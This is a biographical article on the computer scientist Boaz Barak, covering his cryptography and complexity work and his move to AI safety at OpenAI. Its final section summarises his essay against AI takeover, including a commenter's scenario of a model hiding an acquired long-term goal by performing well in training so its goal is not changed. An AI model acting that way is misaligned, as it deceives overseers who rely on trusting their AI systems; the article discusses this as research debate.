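# Boaz Barak: from complexity theory and cryptography to alignment work at OpenAI

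## Who is Boaz Barak, and what path has his career taken?

Boaz Barak (born 1974) is an Israeli-American theoretical computer scientist. He works part time as Catalyst Professor of Computer Science at Harvard University and part time as a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He became known for his theorems in cryptography and computational complexity. He now works on AI safety, and he writes on his profile on the forum LessWrong that he is on OpenAI's alignment team.

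Harvard introduced the Catalyst Professorship in 2024 for senior faculty who want to work in industry without giving up their university posts. Harvard Gazette's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* (2026) names three holders: the stem cell scientist Doug Melton, who also works at Vertex Pharmaceuticals; the applied mathematician Michael Brenner, who also works at Google Research; and Barak, who took up the title in fall 2025. Holders keep their teaching duties. Barak told the Gazette that he values having both perspectives, especially for teaching AI safety to Harvard students. In October 2026 he was posting lecture notes from the second run of that course (Barak, 2026).

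### The three fields

Computational complexity is the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires of any algorithm. Proving that a problem is hard is difficult because the proof has to rule out every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas a single fast algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy. Researchers count an algorithm as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, and they write P for the class of yes-or-no problems that fast algorithms can solve. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, whether or not they can be found quickly. For example, a completed Sudoku grid takes moments to check but may take hours to find. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would give fast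 algorithms for all of NP. Outright proofs of hardness are rare, so a proof of NP-hardness is usually the best available evidence that no fast algorithm exists.

Cryptography depends on such hard problems. For most of its history it was a craft, and its ciphers tended to fail. In *Cartesian Cafe podcast interviews me on cryptography*, a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Tim Nguyen, Barak described some of these failures, from the substitution cipher that Mary, Queen of Scots used in her last plot to the German Enigma machine. In his account, the field changed when it gained a mathematical foundation. A cryptographer now starts by defining what an attacker can do and what counts as a break, and then proves that any successful attack would also solve a computational problem that researchers believe is hard. The basic assumption is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to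 compute but hard to invert, which would be false if P equalled NP.

Cryptographers used this foundation to go well beyond secret messages. Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met, and share no secret, communicate privately. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Barak told Nguyen that people dreamt of flying machines and moon landings long before anyone built them, whereas public-key cryptography seemed so crazy that probably nobody had even dreamt of it. He thinks cryptographers need optimism about what they can construct, since something nobody has proved impossible may turn out to be possible, and pessimism about the adversary.

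AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their designers and users intend. Engineers train a language model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and it may learn something other than what they meant to teach, or behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Alignment researchers therefore work on training methods and on ways to find out what a model has learned to do.

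### From Tel Aviv to Princeton

Barak came to theoretical computer science indirectly. He spent his three years of compulsory service in the Israeli military as a human resources clerk, sometimes in a tent in the desert, and told Nguyen that he left eager to do something intellectual. At Tel Aviv University he began with mathematics and philosophy, then took up computer science mostly because it looked like a good career. He graduated in mathematics and computer science in 1999. By then he had done internships at IBM Research and concluded that he did not work well under a boss. A mentor at IBM suggested a master's degree, which in Israel was a research degree with a stipend.

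Barak went to the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, where he recalls that his first course was Oded Goldreich's on cryptography. Goldreich is one of the founders of the modern mathematical theory of cryptography. Barak "fell in love" with the subject, Goldreich became his adviser, and the master's degree turned into a doctorate. A standard restriction in the field is to treat a program as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs and not its code. Barak's 2004 thesis, *Non-Black-Box Techniques in Cryptography*, showed how much more a security proof can achieve when it also uses the code.

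According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Barak, 2025), Barak was a member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton from September 2003, before his doctorate was formally complete, until July 2005. He then became an assistant professor at Princeton University, where he taught cryptography and complexity theory and received tenure in February 2010. His former doctoral students include Sharon Goldberg, whom he advised jointly with Jennifer Rexford, and Moritz Hardt, who later worked with him as an intern.

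### Microsoft, Harvard, OpenAI

Four months after getting tenure, Barak started work at Microsoft Research New England, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. His CV lists him at Microsoft from June 2010 and at Princeton until June 2011, probably because he took a leave of absence from Princeton. The complexity theorist Madhu Sudan had left MIT for the same laboratory in 2009, officially on a year's leave in case the move did not work out. *The Madhu Move* (2009), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, reported this and called it standard practice. Barak's teaching record is also consistent with a leave, since he taught cryptography at Princeton in spring 2010 and was co-teaching a course for MIT and Boston University students in spring 2011. Princeton Alumni Weekly listed him in 2011 among the tenured professors who had accepted positions elsewhere.

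Barak told Nguyen that he had never intended to go into industry. He preferred living in Cambridge to living in Princeton, and Microsoft's new laboratory excited him because it felt academic. Economists and anthropologists sat next to computer scientists, whereas at a university they would have been in separate buildings. Nobody pressed him to be useful, and he estimated that almost nothing he did there helped Microsoft's profits.

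That freedom was part of the trouble. His manager shielded him from any pressure, but he felt "a little bit guilty" beside colleagues who were shipping software, which was the company's purpose. At a university, research and education are the stated goals, and he said that if the institution drifts away from them, it should feel guilty, not him. He also missed students, because interns stay only a few months, too short a time to watch them develop. At Harvard he had students again but was much busier, with recommendation letters to write and committees to sit on.

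Barak gave those reasons eight years after the move. At the time, in *joining the new harvard*, Barak (2015) emphasized Harvard itself, where he had found a commitment "from the President down" to building one of the best places for theoretical computer science. Sudan was moving with him. Steve Ballmer, the former chief executive of Microsoft, had announced a plan to enlarge Harvard's computer science faculty by half. *Bolstering an already-strong program* (2015), published by Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, attributed the arrival of Barak, Sudan and three others to Ballmer's gift. The school expected all five that fall, but Barak's announcement gave spring 2016, which agrees with his CV, where the Microsoft job ends in January 2016.

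Harvard appointed him Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science. He taught cryptography and the introductory theory course, and from 2021 a graduate course on the theory of machine learning, a field to which much of his research had also moved. In January 2024 he joined OpenAI, at first as a visitor. The Harvard Crimson's *‘Hyped Just About Right’* reported that he had gone on leave that spring, and his CV of April 2025 still lists OpenAI under "Extended visits", next to a semester at the Weizmann Institute. Under the Catalyst appointment, he divides his time between Harvard and OpenAI on a standing basis. The appointment also addresses both of his complaints about Microsoft, since he keeps his students and alignment research is relevant to OpenAI's products in a way that complexity theory never was to Microsoft's.

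Barak's title at Harvard SEAS changed from Gordon McKay Professor to Catalyst Professor, though the post is the same. Harvard SEAS's *Boaz Barak* gives the new title and also lists him as co-director of undergraduate studies in spring terms. Kempner Institute's *Boaz Barak* still gave the old title in August 2026. He is associate faculty at the institute, which is Harvard's center for the study of natural and artificial intelligence.

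### The textbook with Sanjeev Arora

While at Princeton, Barak wrote the textbook *Computational Complexity: A Modern Approach* (2009) with his colleague Sanjeev Arora, whose research had helped establish the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs. They wrote it for advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students, and as a reference for researchers in neighbouring fields such as mathematics and physics. It has 579 pages and more than 300 exercises.

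The book has three parts. The first eleven chapters cover the basic classes, including P and NP, as well as randomised algorithms, interactive proofs, cryptography and quantum computation. Chapter 1, "The computational model - and why it doesn't matter", explains that the choice of an idealised computer makes little difference to which problems count as easy. The five chapters of part two cover lower bounds, which are proofs that a problem needs at least a certain amount of some resource. Such proofs are easier for restricted models of computation, such as decision trees and certain Boolean circuits, than for general computers. The seven chapters of part three return to earlier themes at research level. For example, chapter 11 explains the PCP theorem and proves a weaker version, and chapter 22 gives the full proof. The theorem states, roughly, that one can rewrite any proof of an NP statement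 so that a verifier who reads only a few randomly chosen bits will probably catch an error.

Richard Karp, Michael Sipser and Avi Wigderson, three of the best-known researchers in the field, praised the book in endorsements printed by Cambridge University Press. Wigderson called it "a must for everyone interested in this field". Publishers choose which endorsements to print, and Wigderson was a frequent co-author of Barak's. Leon Harkleroad's review for the Mathematical Association of America, *Computational Complexity* (2009), was much harsher. He liked the book's range and its explanations of why definitions take the form they do, but found so many errors that they "seriously sabotage its potential".

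Harkleroad's examples are fair. The book states that x^φ(n) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n for every x from 1 to n−1, where φ(n) counts the numbers up to n that share no factor with n. This holds only if x shares no factor with n. When n = 4 and x = 2, for example, φ(4) is 2, and 2² leaves remainder 0. He also caught a wrong formula for the inverse of a matrix and a definition of Hilbert spaces that omits completeness. Most of the mistakes he listed are in background mathematics rather than complexity theory, so they harm a specialist less than a student working alone. One misprint did garble the definition of a central concept, the class EXP, although the correct version appears fifteen pages later.

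Goldreich, Barak's adviser, had published a textbook on the same subject a year earlier, and Apon (2010) reviewed the two books together in *Joint review of computational complexity*. The University of Waterloo's *Additional Useful Resources*, a reading list for a complexity course in fall 2024, still suggests both.

### Honours and service

Most of Barak's prizes are for particular papers. Several come from the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS), one of the two leading annual conferences in the theory of computing. The dates below are from his CV.

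| Year | Honour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | FOCS Machtey Award for best student paper (shared) | "How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier" |
| 2002 | FOCS best paper and Machtey Award (both shared) | A paper on coin-tossing protocols that withstand an attacker sitting between the two parties |
| 2004 | Dissertation Award of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Best doctoral dissertation in computer science and engineering |
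| 2007 | Sloan and Packard fellowships | Support for promising researchers early in their careers |
| 2010 | FOCS best paper (shared) | An algorithm for Unique Games, with Arora and David Steurer |
| 2014 | Invited lecture, International Congress of Mathematicians, Seoul | Work on the sum-of-squares method |
| 2014 | *Foreign Policy* magazine's 100 leading global thinkers | A way to verify nuclear warheads without learning their design, with Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston |
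| 2016 | Outstanding Paper Prize, Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) | "How to Compress Interactive Communication", with Mark Braverman, Xi Chen and Anup Rao |
| 2017 | Simons Investigator | Long-term funding for leading theoretical scientists |
| 2022 | FOCS Test of Time Award for 2021 | The simulation paper of 2001 |
| 2022 | ACM Fellow | Contributions to cryptography and complexity, and service to the theory community |
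| 2023 | Outstanding paper, runner-up, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS | "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models", with eight co-authors |

The 2001 paper appears twice because it won a student prize when it was new and the Test of Time Award two decades later. Together, the two prizes are better evidence of its influence than either alone. The *Foreign Policy* listing is the only honor from outside the research world, and the NeurIPS prize is the only one for machine learning.

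Barak chaired the FOCS programme committee in 2014 and has served on the scientific advisory board of *Quanta Magazine*, which covers mathematics and science for general readers. He is a board member and co-organiser of AddisCoder and JamCoders, non-profit programmes that teach algorithms and coding to high-school students in Ethiopia and Jamaica. He taught the course in Addis Ababa in August 2016 and August 2019.

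## What did he prove in cryptography and complexity theory?

### Simulation that uses the verifier's code

The 2001 simulation paper is about zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. Suppose Bob, the prover, knows a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a large network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. He wants to convince Alice, the verifier, that such a route exists without showing her any of it. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also defined what it means to reveal nothing. A protocol is zero-knowledge if Alice could have produced the conversation by herself, or at least a transcript that no efficient algorithm can tell from a real one. Cryptographers call the algorithm that produces the transcript a simulator. Every strategy Alice might follow, including dishonest ones, must have a simulator that works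 without Bob's secret.

Bob cannot use the simulator's method to cheat, even though it produces a convincing proof without the secret, because it relies on retrying, which a real prover cannot do. Barak's *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier* (2008), the full version of the paper, compares the two situations to recorded and live television. A basketball player who makes 10% of their shots has one chance in ten billion of making ten in a row live. If the misses can be edited out of a recording, about a hundred attempts are enough. Similarly, a simulator runs Alice's program, and if she asks a question that it cannot answer, it rewinds her to an earlier point and tries again.

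A simulator that only rewinds treats the verifier's program as a black box. Almost all known simulators worked this way. Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk had proved a limit on them for protocols that have a fixed number of rounds and leave a cheating prover almost no chance of success. If the verifier sends nothing but random bits in such a protocol, black-box simulation works only for statements that are easy to check without a prover. Ran Canetti, Joe Kilian, Erez Petrank and Alon Rosen had found a similar barrier for fixed-round protocols that must stay zero-knowledge while many copies run at once.

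A dishonest verifier can compute her "random" bits by scrambling the prover's last message with a key hidden in her code. Each time the simulator rewinds and changes its message, it gets a new and unpredictable reply, so retrying doesn't help. Using the code in any other way seemed to require reverse-engineering it, which researchers thought was close to hopeless, but Barak found a way to use the code without understanding it.

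In a simple version of his protocol, Bob wants to prove a statement x, and a number n, say 128, sets the level of security.

1. Bob sends Alice a commitment z to a string of zeros. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: Alice cannot read the contents and Bob cannot change them.
2. Alice replies with a string r of n random bits.
3. Bob proves that at least one of two things is true: either x holds, or the envelope z contains a program that outputs r when it receives z as input.

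The proof in step 3 hides which of the two alternatives Bob relied on. An honest Bob relies on his secret about x and doesn't use the zeros in the envelope.

If x is false, Bob can cheat only if the second alternative is true. But whatever program he sealed in the envelope has at most one output on z, and Alice chooses r only after receiving z. The chance that r matches that output is at most 2⁻ⁿ, or about 3 in 10³⁹ when n = 128.

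The simulator, however, has Alice's program, including the random bits that the program will use. It seals the program in the envelope, then runs the program on z to get Alice's reply r. The sealed program therefore outputs r on input z, so the second alternative is true, and the simulator can prove it by following Bob's normal procedure in step 3. The simulator never rewinds, and a key hidden in Alice's code causes no trouble because it is in the envelope with the rest of the program.

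The real protocol is more complicated for two reasons. First, a dishonest verifier's program may run for n² steps or n⁵⁰ steps, so no fixed polynomial limits the time needed to check the second alternative, and ordinary proofs for NP do not cover it. Barak used universal arguments, which build on work by Kilian and Micali and let a verifier quickly check a claim about a computation much longer than she could run herself. Second, the program may be too long for the envelope, so the simulator seals a short digest of it, computed with a hash function. Many programs share each digest, so Bob could cheat if he had unlimited computing power. With realistic power, he would have to find two programs with the same digest to answer two different values of r with one envelope, and the protocol assumes that this is infeasible. Cryptographers call a system with this weaker guarantee an argument rather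 than a proof.

The final protocol has a fixed number of rounds, its verifier sends only random bits, and it stays zero-knowledge when n copies run at once. The protocol's designer has to fix the maximum number of simultaneous copies in advance. Its simulator also has a firm limit on its running time, whereas earlier simulators had a limit only on their average running time. Black-box simulators cannot combine a fixed number of rounds with any one of the other three properties; Barak and Yehuda Lindell later proved this for the firm limit on running time. In *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge*, Barak, Lindell and Vadhan proved impossibility results that apply to all simulators, including those with access to the code, under complexity assumptions that cryptographers do not commonly use.

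### The impossibility of ideal obfuscation

Barak's simulator works because a program's code can be more useful than its inputs and outputs. The same fact is an obstacle to program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but its code reveals as little as possible. A good general obfuscator would protect commercial software. It would also turn a secret-key cipher into a public-key one, because the owner could publish an obfuscated encryption program with the key inside.

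Barak, Oded Goldreich, Russell Impagliazzo, Steven Rudich, Amit Sahai, Salil Vadhan and Ke Yang first published *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* in 2001. They defined an ideal obfuscator as one that turns a program into a "virtual black box": anything that someone can efficiently work out from the obfuscated code, they could also work out by just running the program on inputs of their choice. They proved that no obfuscator achieves this for all programs.

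The counterexample is a program that gives up a secret when it receives its own code. Choose two long random strings a and b, and a secret s. The program P follows three rules:

- If the input is a, output b.
- If the input is the code of some program Q, run Q on a for a limited time, and output s if the result is b.
- Otherwise, output 0.

Someone who can only run P will see only zeros unless they guess a or supply a program that happens to output b on input a. With 128-bit strings, a billion attempts succeed with probability about 2⁻⁹⁸. But someone who has code for P, however scrambled, can give that code to P as input. The scrambled code still works, so it outputs b on input a, and P outputs s.

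This version does not cover circuits, which complexity theorists often use to model programs. A circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length and is too large to be its own input. Barak and his co-authors solved this by having the program supply an encrypted copy of *a* and carry out single logical operations on encrypted bits. Anyone with the code can then use those operations to work through the code one gate at a time.

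P is a contrived program, and it may still be possible to obfuscate many useful ones. The theorem only rules out a general method that achieves the ideal for every program. Cryptographers later used the impossibility result to build a second technique for non-black-box simulation, which does not need universal arguments or collision-resistant hashing.

The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. P does not contradict this definition, because every program equivalent to P reveals s in the same way, so the definition never requires an obfuscator to hide s.

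The weaker goal is useful even though it doesn't explicitly require hiding anything. If a program contains a secret in a branch that never runs, it computes the same function as a copy with that branch blanked out, so an indistinguishability obfuscator has to hide the secret. Cryptographers learned to put many tasks in this form, including encryption that lets a sender later lie convincingly about what they sent. Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi, Mariana Raykova, Sahai and Brent Waters proposed the first candidate construction in 2013, but its security rested on new and poorly understood assumptions. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai gave a construction based on assumptions that researchers had studied for years. It is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that the weaker goal was realistic.

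### The Unique Games algorithm and the 2026 proof

Barak's best-known algorithm is for a constraint problem called Unique Games. An instance has n variables, each taking one of k values, and a list of constraints on pairs of variables. For each value of one variable in a pair, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. With k = 10, for example, a constraint might require x − y to leave remainder 3 when divided by 10.

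If some assignment satisfies every constraint, one can easily find it by trying each of the ten values for one variable and following the constraints from there. If the best assignment satisfies only 99% of them, this method soon follows a constraint that this assignment violates, and goes wrong. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which states that it is NP-hard to tell instances in which nearly all constraints can hold together from instances in which hardly any can. He conjectured that this holds however strictly one defines those two terms, provided each variable can take enough values. The conjecture attracted so much work because of its consequences. As Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), it implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, one of the field's main tools for finding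 approximate solutions.

Arora, Barak and Steurer (2010), in *Subexponential algorithms for unique games and related problems*, gave an algorithm for unique games with n variables that each take one of k values. If some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε⁶ of the constraints, the algorithm finds one that satisfies at least 1 − ε of them in about exp(k·n^ε) steps. For example, when ε = 0.1, if some assignment satisfies 999,999 of every million constraints, the algorithm finds one that satisfies at least 90% of them. With ten billion variables, the exponent in the number of steps is 10k, whereas trying every assignment would give an exponent in the billions.

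The algorithm treats the variables as points in a graph and the constraints as edges between them. Researchers including Konstantin Makarychev, Yury Makarychev and Alexandra Kolla already had good algorithms for expanders, which are graphs where no large part is connected to the rest by only a few edges. Arora and colleagues showed how to break any graph into pieces that are close enough to expanders, while cutting at most 1% of the edges. They measured this closeness by a graph's eigenvalues, numbers that indicate roughly how many nearly separate clusters it contains. Each piece has at most n^ε eigenvalues near the maximum, so any good assignment for the piece lies close to a space of about n^ε dimensions. The algorithm can search that space exhaustively in about exp(n^ε) steps.

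Many known NP-hard problems seemed to have no such algorithm. Arora and colleagues said they had not refuted the conjecture, but they thought their result suggested that Unique Games was "significantly easier" than problems such as Max 3-SAT, which asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses of a logical formula as possible. *unique games a three act play* (2010), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, went further and speculated that the algorithm "could be the start of the end" of the conjecture.

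The Unique Games Conjecture is true. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof found by one of its models, with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. Aaronson quoted the first reactions of the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years. She found the paper horribly written and said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". The release also contained proofs of the best possible NP-hardness results for the conjecture's main applications, and these proofs do not rely on the conjecture.

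The proof and the 2010 algorithm are compatible because NP-hardness allows a reduction to enlarge a problem by any polynomial factor. Proving that Unique Games is NP-hard requires a reduction from a problem such as 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment satisfies every clause of a formula with three variables per clause. The reduction turns any formula with n variables into an equivalent Unique Games instance of size N. An algorithm that solves this instance in about exp(N^0.1) steps also solves the formula in about the same time. If 3SAT needs about exp(n) steps, N^0.1 must be at least n, so N must be at least roughly n¹⁰. A formula with 100 variables would then become an instance of size 10²⁰, which is impractically large even though the growth is polynomial.

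The required growth increases as the instances get closer to being fully satisfiable. With ε = 0.01, the same calculation gives n¹⁰⁰. The 2010 theorem therefore implied that, in a proof of the conjecture, no single polynomial could bound the growth for every ε. Unique Games differs in this way from Label Cover, a similar problem without the uniqueness condition. Moshkovitz and Ran Raz had shown in 2008 that a reduction from 3SAT to Label Cover can keep the size almost linear in n.

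The exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that 3SAT needs exponential time, has since turned out to be false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced the refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to n·log log n/√(log n), where the hypothesis required a constant times n.

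This speedup is small compared with the one for Unique Games. For a million variables, with base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, the new exponent is about 970,000, while n^0.1 is about 4. Unless 3SAT has a much faster algorithm, the reduction must still produce instances of size roughly n¹⁰. An algorithm that takes exp(√n) steps would lower the bound to n⁵. Lipton's blog was therefore wrong about where the algorithm would lead, but the more cautious reading of 2010 has held up fairly well. Unique Games is NP-hard, and on nearly satisfiable instances it is also much easier, relative to its size, than 3SAT appears to be.

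### Sums of squares and hidden cliques

After 2010 Barak looked for stronger algorithms for Unique Games, which led him to the sum-of-squares method. The method proves a bound on a polynomial by writing the difference between the bound and the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, 2x − x² is never more than 1 because 1 − (2x − x²) equals (1 − x)², which cannot be negative. A program can search for such proofs. Allowing polynomials of higher degree d makes the method more powerful, but the running time grows roughly as n^d, where n is the number of variables.

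In 2012 Barak, Fernando Brandão, Aram Harrow, Jonathan Kelner, Steurer and Yuan Zhou showed that a small fixed degree was enough to handle the Unique Games instances that weaker methods of this type could not. This raised the possibility that some fixed degree would handle all instances and refute the conjecture. Given the 2026 proof, that can happen only if P equals NP.

Barak also helped establish the method's limits. In the planted clique problem, someone takes a random graph in which each pair of points is joined with probability 1/2, picks a set of points and joins all of them to one another. The task is to find this set, the planted clique. In a random graph with a million points, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 40 points, so a planted clique of 200 could in principle be identified. But the known fast algorithms succeed only when the clique has at least about √n points,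 where n is the number of points in the graph, which here means 1,000.

Barak, Samuel Hopkins, Kelner, Pravesh Kothari, Ankur Moitra and Aaron Potechin proved in 2016 that the sum-of-squares method does not close this gap. For any fixed degree, it cannot certify that an ordinary random graph has no clique of nearly √n points. For each random graph, they constructed a set of fake statistics that passes every test the method can apply, as if it described a large clique. They chose the statistics by asking what someone who believed the graph contained a planted clique would infer from its simple features, a technique they called pseudo-calibration. Their theorem does not rule out other kinds of fast algorithms, but the sum-of-squares method covers so many standard techniques that the result is good evidence that the problem is hard.

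### Compressing a conversation

Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that one can compress a one-way message to roughly the amount of information it contains. Conversations are harder to compress because each message may depend on the one before, and no message can be shorter than one bit. Two people may exchange a million bits even if each bit tells the listener almost nothing.

Barak, Mark Braverman, Xi Chen and Anup Rao found a partial solution in 2010. If a conversation uses C bits and reveals I bits of information to the participants about each other's inputs, the participants can replace it with a conversation of about √(C·I) bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. With C = 1,000,000 and I = 100, this gives about 10,000 bits. Each participant uses shared random bits to guess the whole conversation. They then compare short digests to find the first place where their guesses differ, correct it and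 continue. They need few corrections when the conversation reveals little information.

They used this to study whether solving many copies of a problem together can take much less communication than solving them one by one. Suppose that two people can solve m independent copies with T bits in total. The conversation reveals at most about T bits of information, so on average it reveals about T/m bits about each copy. To solve a single instance, they can hide it among m − 1 random ones and run the same conversation, which still uses T bits but reveals only about T/m bits about that instance. Compression then reduces the communication to about √(T·T/m), or T/√m, bits. Solving m copies must therefore take at least about √m times as much communication as solving one. They came close to the factor of m that one would naturally expect only in the special case where the two people's inputs are independent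 of each other.

### Verifying nuclear warheads

In 2014 Barak and two Princeton physicists, Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston, published a protocol in *Nature* that applies zero-knowledge to a physical object, a nuclear warhead. A disarmament treaty may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner will not let them learn its design.

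The host country places the object between a neutron source and a set of detectors. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on the material in the way, so the raw counts would reveal the design. Before the test, the host therefore secretly preloads each detector with a count that a genuine warhead will bring up to a publicly known total. Suppose that the total is 1,000:

| Detector | Preloaded | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
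|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 350 | 1,150 |
| B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| C | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees 1,000 at every detector and, as in the simulation argument, could have written down that result without doing the test. Real counts and preloaded counts both fluctuate, but their combined variation is the same for every detector, about 32 in this example, so it reveals nothing about the warhead. The excess of 150 at detector A is far too large to be chance.

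The host could try to hide the fake by preloading detector A with 650. To prevent this, the inspector has the host prepare several sets of detectors, then decides at random which set to use on which object. One of the objects is a warhead the inspector has good reason to trust, such as one they picked from a deployed missile. On that warhead, the doctored detector would show 850. With two objects and two sets, the host escapes detection half the time, and the chance of escaping five independent rounds is 1 in 32.

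The method fully protects only an honest host, because the totals for a fake reveal something about how it differs from a real warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations. Two years later Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico built a working version and used it to compare arrangements of metal cubes.

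## How did he come to AI safety, and what does he think about it?

### From theorems to neural networks

Barak's April 2025 CV shows his research turning towards machine learning around 2019. One of the first results was "Deep Double Descent", which he wrote with Preetum Nakkiran, Gal Kaplun, Yamini Bansal, Tristan Yang and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist at the time.

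The paper addressed a conflict between textbook statistics and practice. According to the textbooks, a model with too many adjustable parameters memorises the noise in its training examples, so as models grow, their error on new examples (the test error) should fall and then rise. But engineers kept finding that bigger networks did better. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that both the textbooks and the engineers were right, and had shown it in fairly simple models. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea on modern image classifiers and translation models, varying the size of the network, the length of training and the number of training examples.

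As the network grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again. The peak came at roughly the size where the network could only just fit all its training examples, and it was highest when some of those examples had wrong labels. This is probably because a network of that size can fit the data in very few ways, so fitting the wrong labels badly distorts its other predictions, whereas a larger network can fit them and still predict well on other inputs. Longer training could produce the same pattern. Extra data moves the peak towards larger networks, so for some sizes more training examples increased the test error.

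Two papers from 2023 are closer to the practical concerns of AI companies. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having new text, but that further repetition quickly loses value. "Watermarks in the Sand" proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any hidden signal from a model's output by repeatedly making small changes that preserve the output's quality.

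### The case against an AI takeover

Barak published his first long argument about AI risk, *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote it with Ben Edelman, a co-author on several of his machine-learning papers, and posted it on his blog, Windows on Theory, and on the forum LessWrong. The organisers of an essay competition on AI risk had suggested it. According to a note in the LessWrong version, the views were closer to Barak's than to Edelman's.

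In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accepted that AI would surpass people in many creative and technical fields over the next few decades, but doubted that it would take control. Their argument depends on the difference between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has played out. An AI pursuing the long-term goal of taking over the world would face people with powerful short-term AIs on their side, so it would have to be much better than those people and AIs combined. Barak and Edelman doubted that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

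They had two main reasons. One was that intelligence helps less the further ahead one looks, because the world is chaotic. A supercomputer beats a rule of thumb at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but not at forecasting the weather on a given day next year. The other was that long-term planning is hard to train. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about 35% of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only about 3 in 100,000 hundred-step attempts do. They therefore expected companies to train AI on short tasks, and saw no reason for such training to regularly produce long-term goals.

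Barak and Edelman also cited Swedish army tests, on which the chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. This is weak evidence, because firms choose chief executives partly for experience and other qualities that the army did not test, and because in the same data the chief executives of larger firms scored higher.

The most serious objection came from a commenter who thought short tasks could produce long-term goals after all. A system that acquired some arbitrary long-term goal during training and understood its situation would have a reason to perform well, because poor performance would lead the training process to change its goal. From the outside, it would look just like a system whose only goal was to do the task. The commenter saw about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem, soon enough to matter and resistant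 to simple fixes. Edelman replied that the story was plausible, but that it would have to happen "all the time" to defeat their argument, since otherwise people could use the systems without such goals. The commenter answered that people might not be able to tell which systems those were. This is a gap in the essay, because the human defenders it describes depend on AI assistants they can trust.

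### From Harvard lectures to OpenAI

In February 2023 Barak spoke at an OpenAI workshop on alignment. In April he gave a three-hour lecture on AI safety in his Harvard course on deep learning, and wrote up part of it as *Thoughts on AI safety*. Its central principle comes from complexity theory: "Verification is easier than creation." Mathematicians can referee proofs they could never have found, and he hoped people could check the work of much more capable machines in the same way.

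He borrowed a rule from the computer scientist Zico Kolter for when an unreliable model is worth using. Suppose a task takes G hours to do yourself, the model gets it right with probability p, and checking its answer takes V hours. If you always check, and do the work yourself when the model fails, you spend V + (1 − p)G hours on average, so the model saves time whenever V is less than pG. For a ten-hour task and a model that is right half the time, checking must take less than five hours. Barak noted that AI still lacked a way to push the probability of an undetected error towards zero by spending more effort on checking, which cryptographers take for granted.

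In the notes, Barak also questioned whether a language model is an agent. Anthropic had trained one of its models on about 10¹¹ tokens (words or parts of words), then used only about 10⁵ human judgements to shape its behaviour. Barak concluded that nearly all the model's intelligence came from imitating humanity as a whole, and he described the result as an engine that both good and bad actors could build on.

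Also in April 2023, he and Scott Aaronson published "Five Worlds of AI", modelled on Russell Impagliazzo's five worlds of complexity theory. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. Futurama and AI-Dystopia are the good and bad versions of a future in which AI changes a great deal but civilisation remains recognisable. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI transforms the world beyond recognition, with people flourishing in the first and dying out in the second. Later that year, Barak, Sitan Chen and Sham Kakade received a grant from the US National Science Foundation for theoretical work on the near- and long-term safety of generative AI.

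He therefore had a record in the subject before he joined OpenAI in January 2024, but he does not seem to have published his reasons for joining. In 2023 he told Tim Nguyen that he felt more at home with a university's goals than with Microsoft's, but this is not evidence of why he chose OpenAI.

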